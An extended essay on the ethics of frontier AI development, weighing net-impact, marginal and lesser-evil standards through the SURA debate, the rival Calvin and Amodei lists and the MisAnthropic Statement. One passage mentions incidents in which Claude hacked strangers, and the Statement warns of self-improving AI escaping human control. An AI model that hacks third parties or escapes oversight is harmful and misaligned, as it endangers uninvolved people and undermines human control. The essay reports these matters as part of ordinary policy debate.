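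A company that has begun developing AI cannot return to the position it was in before it started. In English and American law, a passing stranger generally has no duty to rescue anyone, but someone who takes charge of a helpless person must use reasonable care and not leave them worse off. This is partly because other rescuers may stay away once somebody has taken over. A company that attracted money and researchers by promising to be the careful one may likewise have drawn them away from other efforts to make AI safe. It therefore owes more than a company that never made that promise.

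Horton's idea about willingness also has some force against Anthropic, despite Pummer's criticisms. Zarkesh describes the company's founding premise as a belief that the world would be better off if the people developing AI understood its risks and would take costly action to avoid them. The forecast that Anthropic would do more good than its rivals relied partly on that willingness. If the company later says that a costly precaution is too much to ask, it removes some of the evidence that its net impact is positive.

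### Soares on changing the circumstances

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argues for a stronger duty than any that follows from Costless Good. In a November 2026 essay, he says that people who set out to build superintelligence must do everything in their power to change the circumstances they give as their excuse for racing.

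There is good reason to accept such a duty. The leaders' excuse depends on the circumstances, so they should try to change those circumstances until they no longer need it. They also have a motive not to try very hard, because they are getting rich from the race that gives them the excuse. And few people are better placed to change the race, since governments listen to them and their rivals watch what they do.

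The demand that companies do "everything in their power" is at least as demanding as Singer's principle. But unlike Affluent, who never volunteered to be responsible for world poverty, the leaders of AI companies chose their position and could resign from it. Taken literally, the demand may still be impractical, because a company that used up all its money and goodwill trying to end the race might soon lack the influence to end it. A more workable version would require the company to give up some of its competitive position whenever doing so has a good chance of making the race safer.

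Soares's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't act sensibly given its leaders' own worldview, and part of his evidence is how they talk. In September 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

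A direct answer would have taken no more of Amodei's time, though it might have frightened investors. Governments are unlikely to restrain an industry whose leaders sound relaxed, so speaking directly is among the easiest things a chief executive can do to change the circumstances. However, one interview is weak evidence about a whole company. Zarkesh, who has become critical of Anthropic, still thinks it has done an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks.

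Soares also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. The signatories include Irving, who wants a leading company to pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for campaigning to speed AI up. The two would disagree about Anthropic's best policy, but they can agree that a company shouldn't accept credit for sacrifices it hasn't made. A critic can make that criticism without measuring how far the company falls short of the best action open to it.

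Lobbying is a better test of Soares's duty than interviews, because laws could change the circumstances for every company at once. In October 2026, a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, on which it was based. He did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The Next Web reported that Anthropic would rewrite that part. If Mowshowitz is right about the draft, Anthropic used its influence to seek a change in the circumstances that would not clearly have improved them.

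Zarkesh's letter, published a week after Soares's essay but not in reply to it, describes from the inside the obstacles to such a duty. To Zarkesh, Anthropic's bar for any decision that risked falling behind seemed disturbingly high. Zarkesh now worries that the company will find it hard to support any way of slowing the field that would make it lose its competitive position. Almost every mechanism will face reasonable objections, since training losses are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is and shared safety tests are hard to run. Even Anthropic may be unable to tell whether it rejects a proposal for those reasons or because it would fall behind. Its support for a rule would be most convincing if the rule reduced its lead over OpenAI.

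## Taking part as the lesser evil

A company that can't claim that safety would cost it too much may still claim that it has no better choice. It can admit that building a technology that might kill people is normally wrong, and say that it builds anyway because the alternative is far worse. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. A fire crew has one, for example, when it burns a farmer's field to stop a wildfire from reaching a town. The usual conditions are these:

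1. The harm averted is much greater than the harm done.
2. No less harmful option would avert it.

Philosophers have no agreed figure for "much greater", but a crew that burned ten farms to save twelve others would find few defenders.

A company with a positive net impact can fail both conditions. Suppose the invented company's own models add 10 percentage points to the chance of a bad outcome, while its research and its influence on other developers subtract 12. Its net impact is +2, as before, but it fails the first condition because 12 isn't much greater than 10. A company that added 1 point and subtracted 3 would have the same net impact and a far better claim to be the lesser evil. Now suppose the invented company could have subtracted the same 12 points while adding only 4, by training its models more slowly and testing them for longer. Then it fails the second condition too.

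Anyone who defends a company as the lesser evil has agreed to compare it with its alternatives, and can't switch to defending it by its net impact when a critic names a better one. The second condition is less strict than requiring the company to follow its best policy. A company whose own models are no more harmful than they need to be meets the condition, even if it falls short of its best policy because it could also pay for outside safety research and doesn't.

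Read strictly, the second condition rules out a course only if a less harmful one would avert all the harm. Suppose the company could stay a year behind the frontier, where its models would add 3 points of harm and its research would take away 9. A defender could say that this doesn't count as an alternative, because it doesn't avert all 12. Seth Lazar discussed the same condition in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) and argued that we should weigh the extra harm against the extra protection it brings. Moving up to the frontier would add 7 more points of harm and avert only 3 more, so the extra protection wouldn't justify the extra harm.

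A third, disputed condition is that the person must not have helped to create the forced choice. Suppose the fire chief started the wildfire with a careless cigarette. The town still needs the firebreak, so it would be absurd to forbid the chief to burn the field. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, removes only part of the defence in such cases. Someone who recklessly or negligently brought about the choice can't use the defence against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough. The chief is allowed to burn the field but may still have to answer for starting the wildfire.

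If Remmelt Ellen is right that Anthropic's founders did a great deal to start the race, it doesn't follow that their company should leave it now, but they can't describe it as something that was already under way when they joined. Neither can any company that speeds up because its rivals might, since each such company gives the others an excuse to do the same.

### Jim, dirty hands and forgetting

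Bernard Williams's traveller Jim faces about as clear a lesser-evil choice as anyone. He arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, chosen at random after protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the captain will release the rest, but if he declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Jim wonders whether he could seize a gun and threaten the captain, but that plainly wouldn't work. The captives understand the offer and beg him to accept.

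In Bernard Williams's example, Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting one who would otherwise die with them. The captives beg him to do it, he has no third option, and he had nothing to do with the soldiers holding them. Even so, Williams objected to any theory on which it is obvious that Jim should shoot. A frontier developer has a weaker case for taking part in almost every way. It can only forecast what its rivals will do if it refuses, it has other options, such as slowing down or campaigning for a law, and it has helped shape the AI race. The people whom AI endangers also haven't begged anyone to build it.

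Michael Walzer thinks that someone can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. A captured rebel leader probably knows the location of bombs hidden in apartment buildings and set to go off within a day. The politician orders him tortured, even though he believes torture is always wrong. Walzer thinks this may be the right decision, but that a good person would feel guilty afterwards, not just regret that it was necessary.

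Guilt is easy to feel, and Walzer worried that nobody punishes politicians who do wrong to prevent something worse. He admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who expect to die for their killing and accept death as a punishment they deserve. A company can't feel guilt, but its leaders can say publicly that their work would normally be wrong, and accept penalties and outside control that they would rather avoid. If they tell investors that the work is simply good for the world, they are no longer offering the lesser-evil defence.

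Hannah Arendt doubted that people who defend taking part as the lesser evil go on seeing it as evil. *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) discusses Germans who kept their posts under Hitler and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. Arendt answered that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". Governments could also exploit the argument. The Nazis introduced their measures against the Jews gradually, and at each stage officials cooperated, arguing that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

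Arendt's warning is about sequences of choices. It fits uncomfortably well with Zarkesh's account of Anthropic's drift towards self-improving AI, since each step may have looked slightly better than falling behind. But some officials in occupied Europe used their posts to save people, so Arendt's examples can't show that staying is always wrong. They are a reason to write down at the start which evil one is committing and which greater evil excuses it, and to let someone else check later whether both descriptions are still accurate.

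### Degrees of complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others also carry out. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin set out how to weigh it in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They use four factors:

- how bad the wrong is
- how responsible the contributor is for contributing, which depends on whether they acted freely, knew that they were contributing and knew that it was wrong
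- how much they contributed, including how central the contribution was and whether anyone could reverse it
- how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose

The first three factors are multiplied together, so someone who had no idea they were contributing bears no blame, however terrible the result. Shared purpose adds to the total.

One of Lepora and Goodin's cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The killers controlled many of the camps and took a share of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other agencies stayed because the refugees, many of them children, needed food and medicine. Lepora and Goodin regard this kind of complicity as a real wrong that can still be the right choice on balance.

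A frontier developer creates the danger from its own models, so it isn't an accomplice to that danger. The four factors are more useful for judging its staff, investors and suppliers. An engineer who makes training more efficient and a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour both know what the company is building, but the engineer's contribution is usually more central and harder to undo. That can change if the company won't release a model until the researcher has approved it, because the approval is then as necessary for release as the training.

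Lepora and Goodin also reject the excuse that a contributor turned out to be replaceable. A contribution counts if it would have been essential along some reasonably probable path to the wrong. An investor who was unsure in 2021 whether anyone else would fund Anthropic therefore can't use venture capitalists' later eagerness to invest as an excuse.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, thought that building an atomic bomb was wrong. He worked on one anyway because he feared that German scientists would build one first, and that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944. That March, he recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

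Towards the end of the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The security services had meanwhile compiled a file of allegations that he planned to spy for the Soviets, which he refuted. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with it.

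His departure didn't slow the bomb, which the Americans tested the following July, so leaving had almost no marginal effect. But his justification for taking part had always been that he was doing something he thought wrong to avert something worse, not that his absence would change little. Once the German bomb was no longer a threat, he had no excuse for working on the American one.

Most of his colleagues stayed, although many had joined for the same reason. Some told him they were curious to see whether the theory was right and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and still others feared for their careers. The argument about Japan might have been good, but it was new, and someone who adopts a new reason for staying should check whether it would have persuaded them to join.

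Anthropic plainly has rivals, so its premise hasn't lapsed as Rotblat's did. But a lapse would be much harder to detect, because a rival developer can become somewhat more careful each year without anyone announcing that the threat is over, whereas German scientists either were or weren't building a bomb. A company that justifies its work by its rivals' recklessness should therefore say in advance what evidence about them would make it stop.

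### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, the argument over the lesser evil moved from philosophy journals to blogs. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a position he thought was becoming a consensus among people worried about AI, and named it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he defined it, companies that take alignment seriously must stop, regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. Their concerned employees must quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is morally better than the others. A concerned country must ban or heavily restrict AI, even if it expects other countries, such as China, to carry on.

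Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His backup, Plan C, is for the careful companies to race ahead and use their lead to work on alignment. As Mowshowitz (2026) roughly summarizes it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's argument is that Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so a large part of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. In his view, Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify a pause, while Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff understand alignment. If those companies stop and those employees leave, he argues, Plan C is ruined for the sake of a somewhat better chance at Plan A, and he thinks SURA may harm even that chance.

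The argument is about how two probabilities move. If a is the chance that Plan A succeeds:

**Chance of a good outcome** = a × (chance under a global pause) + (1 − a) × (chance under Plan C)

Suppose the chance of a pause, a, is 10%, and the chance of a good outcome is 90% with a pause and 60% under Plan C. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 9% + 54%, or 63%. If SURA raises a to 15% but lowers the chance of a good outcome under Plan C to 50%, the overall chance falls to 56%. To break even, SURA would have to raise a to 32.5%.

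Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race might put Plan C at only 10%, falling to 5% if the careful companies stop. The total without SURA is then 18%. SURA has to raise a from 10% to just over 15% to break even, because there is much less of a backup to protect. Alexander counts extreme pessimism about alignment among the assumptions that could make SURA reasonable. The others are that racing is wrong whatever its effects, that it uses up valuable time, and that resignations help to win a pause.

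Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he denies that SURA must hurt Plan C. Its extreme forms could, but he expects reasonable ones to help both plans, and he thinks people who leave a major company while raising the alarm obviously do some good. In the formula, both terms would then rise, so there would be no trade-off. He also thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but that this doesn't mean each person or group should. Some can spend all their time on a global pause while others work on alignment inside companies.

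Mowshowitz and Alexander disagree most about who has to prove their case. For Mowshowitz, stopping is the obvious response to finding that you are building something that might kill everyone, and anyone who carries on needs "a damn good reason". A lesser-evil justification works the same way. The act is wrong unless the conditions hold, so a company can't justify continuing by showing that its critics are uncertain. Alexander treats stopping and continuing as two strategies to compare on equal terms, as one would when estimating net impact.

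Irving also complains that Alexander attacks a strawman and admits this deep in his post. A pause that ends if nobody else pauses keeps most of Plan C available, so it may be the less harmful option that the second condition requires companies to look for.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. Decker thinks companies can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring, or by delaying when a situation looks risky, but that only companies with a lead and some market power can take these measures. If the leaders paused, Decker argues, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take greater risks. This is the clearest account of how refusing to take part could raise the danger. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, sponsors the post, though Decker promises that this has no influence on the views in it.

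Decker's other points fit less well with Plan C. Decker argues that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, partly because it would lack the robots to survive without us, so a pause now would waste the careful companies' lead. If so, racing isn't yet averting a catastrophe, and these companies have time to try other things first. Decker also argues that we will never know that we have solved alignment. In that case, a company that stops at the brink to work on alignment won't know when it has finished. Under Plan C, it releases its AI when a rival is about to catch up, whether or not the research has succeeded.

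### If every side that trusts itself races

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C by appealing to Alexander's earlier writing. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right, whereas violence and rhetoric work equally well for anyone. He wrote that people who don't use asymmetric weapons can win only by coincidence.

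Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of this ideal. In his summary, the careful companies first race to the brink of superintelligence, then agree among themselves to pause while they make one AI as safe as they can. He grants that this makes perfect sense to the people pursuing it, but so does a nationalist's plan for America to race ahead and dominate. He thinks the two plans are the same in practice, because both sides believe they are the good guys and must therefore get there first.

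Good intentions don't help a company train a model faster, so racing works equally well for companies with good or bad intentions. Suppose five developers each think they are the most trustworthy. At least four are mistaken, but if they all follow the rule that the most trustworthy company should race, all five will race. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expects companies that adopt Plan C to start treating one another's faster progress or weaker safeguards as threats, although each says it is protecting the public.

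That would damage the plan at its second step. A company racing alone might have six months to work on alignment. If three careful companies reach the brink within a month of one another, the first has at most a month unless the other two agree to wait. They would have to agree when winning is worth most, after years of trying to overtake one another. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be under a month in any case.

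Alexander's best answer is that Plan C is for companies that really take alignment seriously, and that the reckless ones will race whatever principle he endorses. This is partly right, because a moral rule isn't refuted by the fact that bad people would misuse it. But the rule has to guide people who can't be sure which kind they are, and Buterin's objection is strongest as a request for a better test than self-trust. For example, a company could race only while outside evaluators with full access confirm its safeguards. That would be closer to an asymmetric weapon, because a careless company would find the condition harder to meet.

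Buterin proposes instead to spread defensive tools widely and to keep any one organisation from controlling the strongest models, for instance by physically splitting a model's weights across several countries. He also sympathises with companies that publish their weights. Publishing weights would make it harder for one careful company to rule the world, but terrorists could use the published models too, so it carries some of the danger that Plan C is meant to avert.

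### Testing the analogies

Alexander replied to Buterin with analogies. He thinks both American parties are dishonest but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out partway through a race. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask arms manufacturers to stop supplying Ukraine. He would like every country to disarm but doesn't think any country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also stays on Twitter, which he hates, so that bad people don't dominate it.

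Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) offers four others. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own people are more upstanding.

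We can choose between such analogies by asking whether a developer taking part as the lesser evil adds to the danger, and whether the danger would stay the same if that developer abstained.

| Lesser evil | Does it add to the danger? | If it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Voting for the better party | No | The worse party gains |
| Supplying a defending army | Yes, mainly for the attackers | The invader gains |
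| Keeping nuclear weapons | Yes, through accidents and misjudgment | An enemy may attack or make threats |
| Arming a second militia | Yes | The first militia remains |
| Building a second doomsday device | Yes | The first device remains |

An election has a fixed number of winners, so a vote for the Democrats hurts the Republicans' chances. Frontier AI has no such limit, and Anthropic can release a new model without removing one of OpenAI's. The voting analogy does apply to a customer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT, who will pay one developer or the other. It would also apply to the companies if investors had a fixed amount of money for AI, but so far competition has attracted more investment.

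Arms for Ukraine add to the killing, but they can be justified because they mostly endanger soldiers taking part in an invasion, and because Ukraine didn't choose the war. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, exposes everyone to its risk, including people in countries with no AI industry. The result of withholding arms is also known, since the invading army is already in Ukraine. The closest parallel in AI is a company that uses its models to repair software before attackers find the flaws. That could justify giving such models to defenders without justifying a race to superintelligence.

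Alexander's best analogy is to nuclear weapons, because one country's weapons can kill everyone and giving them up alone may be dangerous. Ukraine surrendered the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it. But Alexander is talking about a country that keeps the weapons it has. The equivalent for Anthropic would be to keep selling its present models and stop training stronger ones, which many of its critics would welcome. He could correctly reply that a model loses its advantage within months, so a developer can't rely on what it already has, as a nuclear power can. But nuclear weapons also deter enemies from using theirs, and no one has shown that a stronger Claude deters anyone from training a rival.

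The Twitter example is little help either way, because staying on Twitter does hardly any harm. Pace instead imagines TwitBook, a platform so addictive that it may kill everyone, and FaceSpace, a competitor that is just as deadly but promises to improve once everyone has joined. The number of deaths may not rise if FaceSpace only takes users from TwitBook, but if it attracts new users, it kills people who would have lived and offers a promise to improve in return.

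The second militia clearly adds to the danger, since Mexico would face two coups. But Pace asks what the government should do after it has defeated the cartels, and by then the militia has lost its excuse, as Rotblat did. The same is true in Pace's example of Thirdistan, a country racing to build a world-ending arsenal before the hostile Badistan does. Nobody, however, has stopped the other AI developers. The two analogies are good guides for a government strong enough to restrain every developer, which shouldn't spare one because it meant well, but they don't help a militia decide what to do when the government is about to fall.

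Pace's last analogy doesn't assume that anyone has stopped the first device. Suppose the competitor's device has a 20% chance of going off and the more careful company's has a 10% chance, independently. With both, the chance that at least one goes off is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%, so the more careful company has increased the total risk even though its device is half as likely to go off as its rival's. It can justify its device only if the device also makes the first one less likely to go off. To break even, it has to cut the first device's chance from 20% to about 11%. Even if it removed that danger completely, it would be replacing a 20% risk with a 10% one, which is a thin margin for a lesser-evil justification.

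Plan C is an attempt to describe how the second device could disarm the first. The careful company would use its lead to make a safe superintelligence, which would then presumably keep the others in check. Pace is unfair to Alexander in leaving this out of the analogy, though Alexander's analogies also omit something important, the 10%.

### Whether some risks are wrong whatever their effects

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Mowshowitz says that he isn't a deontologist, but that building something that might kill everyone seems evil by deontological standards. On this view, a developer has no right to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it, even if another developer would be more reckless.

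Few people hold such a view without exceptions. Many deontologists allow breaking a prohibition when enough lives are at stake, and the survival of humanity meets that threshold if anything does. The size of the danger makes imposing the risk a terrible thing to do, but it also makes averting the risk the best excuse anyone could have. A deontologist who accepts such exceptions therefore still has to ask whether the company meets the lesser-evil conditions.

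Someone who allows no exceptions has to say how much risk is forbidden, since even driving to work puts strangers in some danger. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith identified a problem with any such limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a company plans two releases that each carry a 0.9% chance. Each is permissible by itself, but together they carry a chance of about 1.8%, so the company may make either release but not both. One could instead apply the limit to everything the company ever does, but then a company that has been very careful for years may eventually run out of permitted risk, while a new company would start with a full allowance.

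Alexander and Decker would reply that refusing may raise the risk, because if the careful companies stop, people face a more dangerous AI from somebody else. Knowing that the careful companies kept a rule wouldn't comfort those people. Deontologists usually answer that each of us must avoid doing wrong but doesn't have to minimise the wrong done by everyone. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five, even though more people would live.

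That answer is weaker here than in the surgeon's case. The patient who dies to save the other five gains nothing, but if a careful company lowers the total risk, it does so for the same people it endangers. The company is more like a surgeon whose unconscious patient has a 20% chance of dying without an operation and a 10% chance with one. Most people think that surgeon may operate, although the operation itself could kill the patient.

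But surgeons may presume a patient's consent only when they can't ask for it. If the patient is awake and refuses, the surgeon may not operate, however much safer surgery would be. A company can't ask eight billion people for consent, but legislatures can decide on their behalf whether it may run such a risk and on what terms. A company that believes it is lowering everyone's risk should be willing to show legislatures its reasoning and to stop if they say no. Even if its own legislature agreed, it would still have to persuade other countries' governments, whose citizens would die in the same catastrophe.

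## How each standard changes what companies answer for

If a legislature told a frontier developer to justify itself, the company's answer would depend on the question. If asked whether the world is better with it than without it, the company would describe what its rivals would have done in its place. If asked about one release, it would compare its safeguards with those of competing models. If asked why it hadn't done better, it would have to go through the things it had left undone.

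### Who has to prove what

The available evidence can easily fail to show whether a company's net impact is positive or negative. Suppose informed observers put the invented company's net impact anywhere between −4 and +6 percentage points. Critics can't prove that it is negative and the company can't prove that it is positive, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Now suppose the same observers put the gap from the best anywhere between 3 and 12 points. They disagree almost as widely, but all of them think the company could do at least 3 points better, so critics can fairly ask why it hasn't.

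When a company defends its net impact, its critics usually bear the burden of describing what would have happened without it. The company's best evidence is that rivals adopted similar practices, but Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that this may only reflect shared pressure from regulators. Even a clear verdict wouldn't tell the company's current directors what to change. A company can most easily meet this standard by describing its likely replacement as reckless, since nobody can check.

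A critic who judges a company by its marginal effect has to show that a particular decision made things worse. The company will point to what its rivals have released or are about to release. People can check some of this because release dates and published safeguards are public. The critic can then demand that the company reverse the decision or be as careful as its competitor. The company can easily meet that demand by letting somebody else go first, which is the reasoning behind competitor clauses, or by splitting a large step into small ones and defending each separately.

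When critics judge a company by the best action open to it, they must first name the steps it could have taken. The company then has to show why those steps wouldn't have worked. Precedents, internal plans and the advice the company received at the time all count as evidence. This standard leads to specific demands, often with dates.

The easy response here is to choose which demands to meet. A company that did six things worth 0.1 points each and declined one worth 5 points could announce that it had met six of seven demands, though it would have closed only about a tenth of the gap.

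### Two lists of nine

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei each listed nine items about Anthropic, and the two lists barely overlap. Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode AI, an advocacy group. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Calvin was responding to how Anthropic had answered criticism of its leaked draft bill, and that on 19 October he complained that the company was still not engaging with the central issue. Mowshowitz describes Calvin's underlying question as what Anthropic even is. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had been commercially costly and had made AI safer.

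The table sorts both lists by what each item must be compared with to count for or against the company. A few items could fit in more than one row.

| Compared with | Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's costly measures |
|---|---|---|
| A world without the company (net impact) | None | An essay on AI policy; support for export controls; detailed risk reports |
| The same company without this decision (marginal effect) | An in-house chip team; $500 billion of computing deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Holding back its Mythos models; strict biology filters; refusing to sell to companies based in China |
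| The best the company could have done (gap) | A weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use; a draft bill that would override state laws | Arguing for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one that passed |
| Its own words and apparent motives | Dropping its commitments to stop alone; a letter to Congress about Claude's hacking; the remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Its clash with the US Department of War; a planned gift of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund |

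Calvin has nothing in the top row, because none of his items implies that the world would be better without Anthropic. Amodei's most general argument, which he calls the "race to the top", belongs there. He argues that a company at the frontier shows that AI can be built responsibly, and rivals then have to match it. He wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised follows from this strategy, which works much better for a company at the frontier. That explains why Anthropic wants chips and computing power. But Calvin was asking what sort of company buys so much of both while its chief executive calls on the industry to slow down. Amodei replied briefly that these were ordinary business decisions that Anthropic had made before the call.

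Amodei also claimed that his list far outweighs Calvin's. Suppose he is right, and his nine measures raised the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points while Calvin's nine items lowered it by 4. Anthropic then improved the chance by 2 points over the year. But if it could have taken all nine measures without doing anything on Calvin's list, it still fell 4 points short of what it could have achieved.

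His best reply is that Anthropic couldn't have, because its influence depends on the spending. Suppose the chips, the computing deals and the faster research account for 3 of the 4 points lost. If dropping them changed nothing else, the total would rise from 2 points to 5. If Anthropic also lost its place at the frontier, so that its good measures added only 2 points instead of 6, the total would fall to 1. Giving up the spending would raise the total only if Anthropic kept more than half of its influence.

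How much influence a company keeps in second or third place is a question of fact, and neither list contains much evidence on it. Amodei supplied a little in November, in a footnote to the second part of his essay on pacing. He writes that a company behind the leader can also push its rivals towards better practices, though with less force, and that people often assume it can't. He also grants that being ahead accelerates the field. Both admissions are in tension with the remark about second place.

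Amodei chose his items partly by how much they cost Anthropic, but none of the three formulas includes that cost. A safeguard that costs nothing might be worth several points, and a filter has no value for anyone else if it prevents nothing, even if it loses the company $1 billion in sales. Sacrifice is better evidence about motives, since a company that only pretended to care about safety would be unlikely to give up much revenue for it. But Mowshowitz, who accepts that the measures were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, believes that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

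The strongest item on Amodei's list is the delay to Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February, gave them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and made them generally available in June, after it had built stronger safeguards. Amodei thinks this probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. Defenders probably gained time from the delay, because Anthropic did not say until October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay would have achieved little if a rival had released an equally capable model in March. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, points out that Amodei put no figure on the revenue lost or the risk avoided. A critic could accept his whole account of the delay and still ask whether six months would have been better than four.

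### Where they disagree about facts

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's items better (the letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill), and he took responsibility for them. In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei doesn't think it was wrong to make mistakes at this rate, because the right number of errors isn't zero. That position is respectable for decisions made under pressure, and it fits the view that a good choice can turn out badly. It is less persuasive for the letter, which Anthropic could have held for another day of checking with little harm to the company. In the letter, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and it later walked this back.

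Amodei defended dropping the commitments to stop unilaterally and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. In effect, he claimed that a binding promise would have prevented Anthropic from taking a better option. One could test the claim by asking for a situation in which the old commitment would have forced a worse choice. Anthropic's (2023) page for its Responsible Scaling Policy lists four revisions after version 3.0, the last in July 2026. That supports Amodei's point that a company can't foresee everything, but it also supports the complaint that a policy revised every month or two binds nobody.

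The most detailed dispute was over the draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had publicly defended it before Calvin wrote his list. The draft would let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Cimino called the power to halt a model substantial and compared the arrangement to how courts already handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

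Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the comparison. He argues that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary in size, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government has to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He and Cimino read the same clause but disagree about how large the danger is, and therefore about how much delay a court may add.

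They also disagreed about what was achievable. Cimino said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere, and that a company must take this into account if it wants to make progress. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulating a bill is stating what it asks for. His argument is stronger, because Anthropic could have started with a stricter draft and compromised later. Cimino did promise to revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

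Calvin made another argument, which needs no baseline. According to 凤凰网, he said that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have held them up as proof of greed. This is a good test of whether people judge their own side by the same rule as others. To apply it fairly, one would have to imagine that OpenAI had also done Amodei's nine things, which might make it look rather different to Anthropic's staff.

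Both lists are consistent with Mowshowitz's verdict that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be insufficient. Amodei's nine items support the first part of that verdict, and Calvin's support the second. Mowshowitz's complaints about the bill are more useful to Anthropic's directors than his verdict, because each complaint implies a specific amendment.

### What the MisAnthropic Statement measures

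Four weeks later, Anthropic faced a different kind of criticism. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the MisAnthropic Statement and published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher who wrote a book on complicity, also signed.

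The three-sentence text applies none of the three standards. The signatories first contrast what Anthropic warns about, self-improving AI that escapes human control, with what it is racing to build. They then contrast its safety branding with its weakened pledges and self-serving lobbying. Both sentences compare the company with its own words. In the last sentence, they write that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", which judges it against a threshold that every frontier developer might fail to meet. They don't claim that the world would be better without Anthropic, that a rival is safer, or that a particular alternative was open to it.

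Besides leaving out net impact, they urge people to reject Anthropic's attempt "to amass power in the name of the greater good", which means they reject the form of argument that the company's case for existing depends on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Buterin has a similar objection to everyone who trusts themselves joining the race.

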